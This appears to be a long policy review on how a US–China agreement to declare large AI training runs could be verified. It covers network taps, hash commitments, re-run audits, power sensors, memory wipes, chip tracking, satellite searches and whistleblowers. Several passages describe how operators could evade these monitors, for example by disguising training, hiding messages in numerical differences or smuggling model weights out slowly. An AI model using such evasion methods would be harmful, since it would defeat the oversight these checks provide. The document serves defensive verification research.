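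Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as biotechnology, and call the challenges of controlling it "insurmountable". They think military AI will look like civilian AI except deep in its code, and that both armies and economies will depend on it. They suggest that states should regulate how others use such technologies instead of limiting who has them. However, their forecast is about AI in military systems, and their comparison leaves out the means of producing weapons and components such as microprocessors, so it offers little direct evidence about data centres.

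Daley places data centres "uneasily between" silos and biotechnology, because a large one is a fixed installation like a silo but as versatile as a fermenter. An agreement to declare large training runs makes detection easier, because inspectors do not have to decide whether a model is military.

The agreement does much less to protect secrets. To measure a training run, inspectors might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training work. Daley warns that they could then learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that transparency could speed the transfer of technology between the rivals. That would hurt the leading state most, since its rivals could learn more from it than it could from them.

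### Whether the leader would join

The argument so far assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. Daley makes the same assumption and says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

A state that leads in AI and expects to stay ahead might reasonably object to making declarations, because they would mainly help the follower. It may also have another way to stay safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation might be unnecessary if strict export controls on chips and very strong security around models preserved the American lead.

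A state that recognises the dangers of advanced AI can still see a reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes the argument that, if a rival will race anyway, joining in adds only slightly to the risks but greatly reduces the rival's chance of a decisive advantage. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it.

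Fear of losing control of AI can give a state reason to accept limits, because it could win the race and still suffer a disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives an example in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Building is therefore less dangerous than holding back. But if an agreement and its inspectors brought the chance of a secret Chinese superintelligence below 10%, holding back would be safer. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

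*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates when a leader would keep to a joint moratorium instead of racing on while its rival pauses. With the symbols simplified, the condition is:

C ≥ (W × A × L) ÷ R − 1

C is the harm from a catastrophe and W is the harm from coming second, both relative to the value of winning. L is the leader's chance of losing if both sides pause, and R is the risk that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe. A ranges from 0 to 1 and increases with how much a state improves its odds by racing alone.

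Suppose R is 10%, W is 1 and A is 0.5. A leader with a 40% chance of losing will keep to the moratorium only if a catastrophe would be at least as bad as winning would be good. If its chance of losing is 20%, a catastrophe that only wiped out the gains from winning would be enough. A more secure leader therefore finds a moratorium attractive at a lower level of danger.

This seems to contradict Daley's view that a leader has little reason to join. But the formula assumes that a joint pause leaves the leader just as likely to win, whereas Daley is considering monitoring that weakens the leader's advantage. A leader's choice may therefore depend on both how much it fears AI and whether the treaty preserves its lead.

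The actual lead looks modest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and warns that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to this gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the gap from how long a leader could halt and still remain ahead, which depends partly on how fast its knowledge spreads, so the United States could not necessarily halt safely for seven months. If a rival can catch up within months, pursuing a monopoly is a poor bet unless those months are enough to make the lead permanent. Nobody knows whether they would be, and that uncertainty gives a cautious leader some reason to want warning of its rival's training runs too.

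There are also reasons to doubt that a rival will race regardless. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state which races makes racing look more attractive to its opponent, so restraint can lower the chance of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that only the US government appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. A government's public messaging is weak evidence of what its laboratories are doing, but the finding is still a reason not to treat a Chinese race as certain.

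Trachtenberg's objection is weaker if monitoring works. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state with hostile aims can still be a safe partner, because its rival would notice cheating and respond. The parties also need not want the same thing from a treaty. The leading state might sign to protect its lead, while its rival signs to avoid a surprise. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage, often in the same negotiation, as the Nixon administration did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

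### Separating proof from secrets

Even if both governments want a deal, they need a form of access that both can accept. Daley's main design requirement is what he calls filterability, which means that inspectors should be able to obtain proof of compliance without learning anything else. The inspected party should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) introduced the idea of demonstrable control. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, but it cannot stop the inspector from turning their head, or prove afterwards what they remember. With a fixed camera, the two sides can agree on the line of sight and the resolution. The host must also be able to confirm that the camera works as promised. This can be awkward with advanced equipment, because the inspecting party may have to reveal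 its own secrets to prove that it isn't spying, so old and familiar technology is often more reassuring.

Software might protect each side's secrets better than human inspectors. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can read a program line by line to confirm that it stores and sends only the agreed result, which nobody can do with a person. But he doubts that the commercial tools now available for such private computation would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A neutral inspectorate could also keep the secrets if both sides trusted it, but they might fear that a rival would infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

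Better analysis makes filtering harder, because it can extract secrets from data that once looked harmless. A series of bare totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Daley expects analysts to combine such data with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications. They can also store the data and analyze it again with later AI systems, so the inspected party has to guess what its rival will eventually be able to infer. Vaynman made a similar point in 2021, arguing that states once had a good sense of what they needed to hide but that AI makes this much less clear. She concluded that AI would make arms control agreements less likely overall, even though it helps to detect violations.

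In the invented example, the meter cut the leak to 0.7 per unit of access and made a deal possible. If the rival's analysts learned to extract more from the same readings and the leak rose to 0.9, the inspected party could tolerate access of only about 0.56. The inspecting party would still need 0.6, so the deal would fail even with the same meter. Better analysis might also lower the amount of access needed, but the inspected party has to plan for the worst case. Daley describes how the problem can then get worse. The inspected party withholds data, so its rival becomes less certain and insists more on access, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use the remaining doubt to demand still more.

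Daley proposes that the treaty's technical body test how much its data reveals when analysts query it repeatedly and combine it with other sources. The body would also limit how long anyone may keep the data. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. No rule about inspectors' data can control what an intelligence service works out from information it gathered elsewhere.

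## Checking declared data centres

When a state declares a data centre, inspectors learn where its chips are but not what the chips have been doing. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must check that the operator describes its declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, and that the declared work accounts for all the computing the site did. They must also look for undeclared data centres, which takes different methods.

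An operator can pass some of these checks and fail another. In the imagined Texas case, the operator says that two companies each trained a model below the threshold. Inspectors can test whether this is true by comparing the models with the training records, and can test compliance by adding up the FLOP in each run. They must then check whether the two runs and the ordinary work for customers account for seven weeks at close to full power. If these account for only 60% of the load, the operator also used the site for something else, even if everything in the declaration is true.

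### Chips, cables and power meters

Baker and colleagues describe three technical routes to verifying compliance. Inspectors can use security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, or sensors that measure physical effects such as power use. (Three more routes rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.) Each route could in principle be enough alone, but a treaty could combine several so that a cheater would have to defeat them all.

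The chips themselves could provide the most complete evidence. Many can already prove their identity and report which software they are running, a function called attestation. Some also offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area and lets outsiders confirm which program is running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes both as existing technology.

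A chip's report is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. China has little reason to trust reports from an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about reports from a Huawei chip. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it. They also expect that any new security feature would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

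A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange adjustments to it, so the traffic between them contains detailed evidence of their work. Engineers can add taps to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. Such devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could make them together in an older factory. Analysing the captured data is harder, and Baker and colleagues list the task of showing from it that a cluster ran only the declared work as an open problem.

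Sensors reveal less about a company's secrets. Inspectors can use power readings to estimate how much computing a site did, then compare the estimate with the total for the declared jobs. Sensors also work at existing sites. However, researchers still need better ways to predict how much power a given job should draw, and inspectors would need trusted computers to re-run parts of the declared work.

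Sensors may also help to tell training from inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only on recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

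This method did better against disguises than the software tested in two earlier studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises. That software used labelled examples to learn how to recognise AI training. It was 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% against some disguises that were not in those examples.

However, Kimpson's method depends on an honest and complete set of reference recordings. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor's alarm stayed on for almost all of the chip's idle time, so inspectors would notice the mistake. If the recordings included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can test the monitor with known training work, but this exposes only some of these failures.

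The experiment also used only one chip and a tiny model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 5,900 chips would produce about 16,000 false alarms a day. The 8.8-hour figure is a weak estimate because it rests on a single alarm. A real system could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has yet shown how well that works.

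### Following one job through an audit

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that combines taps with later audits. Cankaya, a member of MIRI's technical governance team, published the design in June as a working paper and invited other experts to find its mistakes. Engineers would add the system to existing data centres, ideally within weeks or months and for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware.

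The design relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, the smallest change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. An operator who hands over a record's hash therefore keeps the record secret but can't later substitute another, an arrangement cryptographers call a commitment.

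Suppose the Texas operator declares that its site does only inference, and China wants to check. A customer asks a model there to summarise a contract.

1. The request enters over a fibre-optic cable, and the summary leaves the same way. A tap that China trusts copies all the traffic on the cable, without knowing where one customer's request ends and the next begins.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of traffic. Only the hashes go to the Chinese inspectors.
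3. The American operator receives an identical copy of everything the tap sends out. It calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which is a list of claims about the work behind each group of hashes.
5. Later, perhaps months later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into an auditing environment, a small group of isolated computers inside the data centre. It also supplies the model and the settings needed to repeat the job.
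6. At least three sets of computers, trusted by the United States, China and a third party respectively, check that the data match the hashes. They then run the model on the contract again to see whether it produces the same summary, and check the job against the treaty's rules.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short answer in a format fixed beforehand goes to both governments. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes that the computers checked.

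The audit can also end early. If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit. If the model produces a different summary, the operator may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. Cankaya does not say how investigators would tell a fault from a violation.

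The audit covers two of the parts that Baker and colleagues describe, testing whether the operator told the truth and whether the job followed the rules. Accounting for everything the site did also requires explaining nearly all the data that leave it. Sending out a model from an undeclared training run would create traffic that no honest inference job could reproduce. But much ordinary traffic is unrelated to running a model, and Cankaya asks other experts how much of it an operator could realistically explain.

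### Inference is easier to check than training

For inference, the monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred chips that work closely together, so the taps have to handle only questions, answers and files. A large training run spreads over many such units, so inspectors may have to monitor the whole cluster as one unit. Otherwise they would need to tap the internal cables, which carry far more data. Cankaya suggests sampling the traffic on those cables, and the engineering firm Amodo Design is testing whether passive taps can work at the necessary speeds.

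To verify an agreement to declare large training runs, inspectors must confirm that a site declared for inference is not secretly training a model, and that a declared training run is as large as its developer says. Cankaya's design is more developed for the first check. It collects evidence of each computation so that the same system could also enforce rules on which models a company may use and for what. The agreement itself requires less detail. It needs only a reliable count of the FLOP in each run, although inspectors must still know which computations belong to which run.

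Checking a job by re-running it also requires the re-run to give exactly the same result. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. Cankaya argues that operators can make inference repeatable if they record the chip type, the software, how the chips are arranged and the number of requests processed together. In one demonstration, Cankaya's software reproduced these rounding effects for a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

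If auditors could not repeat a model's answers exactly, they would have to tolerate small unexplained differences, which could hide messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could use these differences to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition would close most of this gap. Even then, a tap at the edge of a site would not directly prevent a hidden computation, only the export of its results, so the paper recommends additional checks on what the chips are doing.

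Memory wiping is one such check. It targets the half-finished model that a secret training run has to store somewhere. Inspectors can require the operator to overwrite the machines' memory with data generated from a random number, then demand randomly chosen pieces back within a very short time. An operator who had kept something else in memory would lack some of the pieces and could not recalculate them fast enough. samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes* that Amodo Design tested this method on H200 hardware. From those tests, the firm estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Including the disks might take more than a day, because they are slow to write to.

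### Why neither state has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya assumes that each government distrusts every chip the other supplies, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits that an inspector could see. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips.

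The design therefore requires both states to trust optical splitters. In the simplest kind, two glass fibres are fused together so that light travelling in one is split between both. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope or send it to a laboratory. Splitters give both governments the same copy of whatever leaves a tap or the auditing environment. If a Chinese tap sent home a trade secret along with the hashes, the American operator would see the extra data.

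A tap might also be designed to hide a message in the exact timing of its signals. The operator can prevent this by receiving each signal and resending it on a regular schedule. China would then worry that the operator had altered the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the Chinese equipment for comparison. When the system needs random numbers, Cankaya and colleagues have each side commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the system combines the two so that neither government can choose the result to suit itself.

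Re-running a large model takes powerful chips that are too complicated for even their owner to trust fully. Cankaya proposes controlling them with a small, simple computer, which gives them the model and the customer's question but not the answer that the operator reported. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match with an answer it has never received, so it has to do the calculation.

If the checks use several independently built machines, a cheat would have to fool all of them in the same way at the same time. The protection weakens if the machines share parts, software or design flaws, so each should come from a different supply chain.

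### What guards and inspectors still have to do

These checks fail if data can bypass the taps. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cables to the taps, everyone who enters, and every device they touch. Sensors would monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters and other simple components. Cankaya considers seals and other ways of revealing tampering useful but insufficient against a powerful state.

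Stopping every leak from a large data centre is probably unrealistic. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to keep hidden transmission below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, so a leak that slow could still carry a short message but not a large trained model.

The auditing environment needs much stricter protection because the inspecting party's own computers handle the operator's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the environment might be as small as three server racks, so guards could protect it far more closely than a whole data centre. The two governments would also have to agree on how to install and power it without creating a hidden connection.

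### A neutral data centre for audits

Harack and colleagues also proposed separating the recording of work from the checking of it, but their audit would take place in a second data centre. The operator's own data centre would produce the commitments, using either confidential computing or taps. The operator would later reveal the underlying data inside the second data centre, which both governments would have inspected and would continue to monitor. This site would preferably be in a neutral country, and in normal operation nothing could enter or leave it without both governments' consent.

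| | Cankaya's design | Harack and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the audit | Inside the inspected data centre | In a separate, jointly verified data centre |
| Movement of secrets | They stay in the building | They travel to the neutral site and are deleted after the audit |
| Number of audit sites to guard | One in each monitored data centre | One or a few |
| Reliance on other states | A third party supplies computers | A neutral country would probably host the site |

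Cankaya's arrangement is easier for the inspected party to accept, since its data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The inspecting party has more reason to worry, because its computers and perhaps its confidential tests sit on its rival's territory. A neutral site treats the two more equally, but it concentrates many secrets in one place, so both governments might want to be able to wipe or destroy its memory if someone attacked it. Cankaya acknowledges that fewer auditing environments would mean fewer places where secrets could leak.

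Harack and colleagues also suggest using neutral data centres for AI development itself. Auditors could then check the work on site, and a state that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there. This would make promises more credible, but it would require far more of a government than telling its rival about a training run. Even a small neutral site for audits faces security problems for which they know of no robust public solution.

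### How many jobs inspectors need to check

Re-running every job could take as much computing as the original work, so inspectors would check a random sample. If they check a share *s* of all jobs, and *k* jobs have false declarations, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If inspectors check 0.1% of jobs, each false declaration has a 99.9% chance of going unchecked. With 1,000 false declarations, the chance that all of them go unchecked is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so inspectors have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 5,000 false declarations, that chance rises to 99.3%.

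These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false declaration they check. The last column of the table gives the figures if they recognise only one in ten.

| False declarations | Chance of catching at least one if inspectors recognise all they check | Chance if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

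Inspectors could make up for poor recognition by checking ten times as many jobs, but only if each false declaration has an independent chance of being recognised. If one method of deception evades the auditing software every time, a larger sample doesn't help. A tenfold increase also can't be relied on to make up for poor recognition if the operator can influence which jobs the inspectors choose, or if some work never enters the records.

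Cankaya's version of the formula calculates the chance of detection from the number of checks. If one job in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false job, whether the site ran a million jobs or a billion. Large data centres therefore don't need proportionally larger audits.

The treaty must define a job carefully, however. If an operator records a secret seven-week training run as a single job, a 0.1% sample has only a 0.1% chance of including it. If the system records the same run minute by minute, the run produces 70,560 entries, of which the sample will contain about 70. Inspectors are almost certain to check some of the false entries for a violation that large, but they still have to recognise them as false.

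Sampling also makes slow methods more practical. As an alternative to the auditing environment, Cankaya suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which would keep the data on the operator's own computers. A system called zkLLM took about 803 seconds on a single chip to produce one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. A site with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of that day's requests were false. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips.

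The argument for sampling is that it deters cheating. A state that wants to appear compliant has to avoid being caught even once, so it should be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds what it hopes to gain. Old records can add to the deterrent, because inspectors may recheck them with better software that the cheat could not anticipate. Cankaya concedes that a state could first practise its deception in secret on a copy of the system.

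False alarms weaken deterrence too. If the software wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs, 1,000 checks a day will produce about ten false alarms. Officials may learn to dismiss them, and a cheat can hope that they will dismiss a real violation as well.

### What engineers have built by late 2026

Inspectors could start visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for AI audits. The highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but the framework's developers say audits at this level are not yet feasible.

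*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, including live tours in which an auditor directs the camera. Such tours can help confirm that chips are where their owner says they are, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI treaty could adopt.

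The more ambitious parts are much less mature:

| Part of the system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Attestation and confidential computing in current products | Chips that rival states would both trust |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests on individual chips | Tests on whole clusters and against operators who adapt |
| Network taps | Commercial taps, for example in stock exchanges | A working version that both states can check |
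| Exact re-running | A slow demonstration with a small model | Fast repetition of large models and training runs |
| Memory wiping | Early hardware tests | Faster wiping of disks and a method for network switches |
| Auditing environment | Similar but simpler devices for examining nuclear warheads | A version for AI |
| Neutral data centre | A written proposal | A secure design, a host country and a building |

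Cankaya and colleagues have designed the tap in detail but have not yet validated it on hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built equipment that removes hidden signals from traffic at that higher speed, so the simulation's slowness reflects its early stage of development more than a physical limit. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

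A demonstration would not show that the system can withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress on the remaining problems. They recommend pilot projects and attacks by friendly experts to find weaknesses. This work could begin before any treaty, since a company could volunteer a small cluster.

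In the meantime, Scher and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Under their draft treaty, if the technical body decides that it can't adequately verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what they are computing, and the rule suits a treaty that puts preventing superintelligence above almost everything else. Governments that want only advance notice of each other's large training runs would probably not shut down working data centres to get it. They would have to start with visits, operators' records and power meters, and accept that some violations might go undetected.

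## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Visits, operators' records and power meters only help at sites that inspectors know about. A government could follow every rule at its declared data centres and secretly train a forbidden model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheat will take the route least likely to be detected, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations at known sites but find only 20% of hidden sites, a cheat who builds a hidden site faces a 20% chance of detection, and better monitoring at known sites would not raise it.

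Showing that no hidden site exists is also harder than showing that one does. One engineer with photographs might prove that a site exists. A search that finds nothing makes a hidden site less likely but doesn't rule it out, and how much less likely depends on how good the search was. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden data centre, and its search would detect such a centre half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. If the search would detect a centre 90% of the time and still finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%.

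Accounting for chips could solve part of this problem. A hidden data centre needs chips, so if inspectors could account for every AI chip ever sold, they would know that nobody had enough left over to fill one. Koopmanschap and Barten think today's supply chain makes it feasible to track new chips. They treat finding chips that owners already have as a separate task, and expect it to be the first part of verification to fail if dangerous training runs come to need less compute.

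### Following new chips from the factory

Inspectors would register each new AI chip where it is made, then follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is another bottleneck in the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Under their scheme, governments would block chips from going to buyers outside the system and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

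Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, rather than every chip, from manufacture to destruction, with the help of visits and cameras. Suppose factories ship a million chips and a state diverts 10,000 of them. Inspectors who ask to see 300 chips chosen at random have a 95% chance of asking for at least one that is missing. The chips would need identity numbers that are hard to forge, or an owner could show inspectors the same chip twice.

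Trade and bank records can supplement these checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres, and requiring banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. It cites as a precedent Blue Lantern, an American programme that checks the buyers of defence exports before and after shipment. Such records are weaker evidence than physical inspection of a chip, because a buyer can use front companies or avoid imports altogether.

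For an agreement between the United States and China, China's domestic chip production is the larger gap. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Inspectors would therefore need access to chip factories in China as well as TSMC's in Taiwan. Koopmanschap and Barten think that factories able to make the most advanced AI chips are too large and complex to hide, and that this will probably remain true for some years.

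### Where the existing chips are

Tracking chips from the factory does not cover those that owners installed before the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the company. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

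These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI measures the world's stock in that unit. A total of 20.2 million would fit the growth since then. If the total is in H100-equivalents, the number of physical chips is smaller, because one new chip can do the work of several H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could also trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is loose, since that many chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each, and one such site could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

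The limit also assumes that the traced chips are doing no harm, but knowing which company owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Knowing that an American cloud company owned a few hundred thousand chips would do little to reassure Beijing if the company would not disclose their address. The Decoder also notes that Epoch AI's totals come from financial reports and analysts' estimates. A 1% error in a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 each.

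A treaty would improve on these estimates by making owners declare their chips, which inspectors could then count. The unexplained gap between sales and declarations would show how many chips were still to be found, but not where they were.

### What satellites and power records can find

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is usually visible from above. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for this equipment along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory of the same size rarely has all three. The analysts then use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate the site's power, and from that its computing capacity.

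The signs become less distinctive as sites get smaller. The table uses the estimates of Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | What else looks or behaves like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, on an unusually small building | Factories and cryptocurrency mines draw similar power |
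| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Ordinary chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial buildings in the United States alone |

A data centre's power draw is a rough guide to how many chips it holds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 10 megawatts would power about 7,700. At four of the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, each 10 megawatts supports between about 8,000 and 12,000 H100-equivalents. But chips do more computation per watt each year, so a building that draws 10 megawatts will hold more computing power in future.

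The claim that satellites can detect data centres down to 10 megawatts has much weaker support. It rests on one image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the classifier was not tested on any between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that more effort, or an intelligence agency's equipment, might reveal smaller sites.

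Recognising a known data centre in a picture is also much easier than finding an unknown one somewhere in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at known sites but poor for finding unknown ones. Even very large data centres can look too generic to pick out.

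Photographs can show whether a known site matches what was announced or permitted. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, the permits on offer to Elon Musk's company xAI covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones.

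Epoch AI often starts its search with a public clue. For example, its analysts read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, looked for freshly cleared land in satellite images, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* had reported 15% for November 2025, a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten also used.

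The other 54% is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and those that opened from 2024 onwards, and its database is mostly American. However, Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. The classifier stopped working at a tenth of that size. A small public research group's results are a poor guide to what the CIA can find, but they come mostly from companies that file building permits and issue press releases, which a government hiding a data centre would not do.

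Electricity records can also help identify data centres, because their load stays high and flat at night, when most commercial buildings use less power. But smelters and paper mills show the same pattern, as can cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137, some of them far above 10 megawatts. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a government can keep a site out of those records by supplying the power itself.

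Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They stress that this range is very uncertain.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies

Human sources can reveal things that satellites can't, such as what a building is for. In papers on large models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A hidden data centre would also need builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and officials to approve the money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible within a year, far sooner than most of the technical methods.

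An employee who wants to report a violation needs a safe way to do it. Email is risky if the government may be watching the employee's computer. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody who reported something would stand out. Inspectors could show each employee the part of the company's declaration that concerned their work and ask whether it was true. A company might hold back staff who know about a secret project, or send impostors, but those who took part in the deception could report that too.

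Evidence that rewarding whistleblowers works comes mainly from finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe how three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million. But they were reporting to their own government, which wanted the information. An engineer who reports a secret state project to a rival power may be charged with treason, so a reward may be less persuasive.

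For this reason, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires its members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. The United States has made similar offers. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. These laws show that a government will admit such people, but not how many violations whistleblowers would report.

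Payments can tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when investigators can independently confirm the report. Scher and colleagues left payments out of their draft partly because other governments may see such rewards as paying citizens to betray their country. Asylum can also be abused, since a country could use it to recruit its rival's best engineers.

In an interview, inspectors look for facts that an employee did not mean to reveal. For example, two people who have rehearsed the same story may still disagree about who ordered the chips or when a building opened. Interviews are an established part of inspection, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal, well-prepared staff. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but advise against developing them because governments could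 use them for repression. Interviewers might also try to learn trade secrets, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand.

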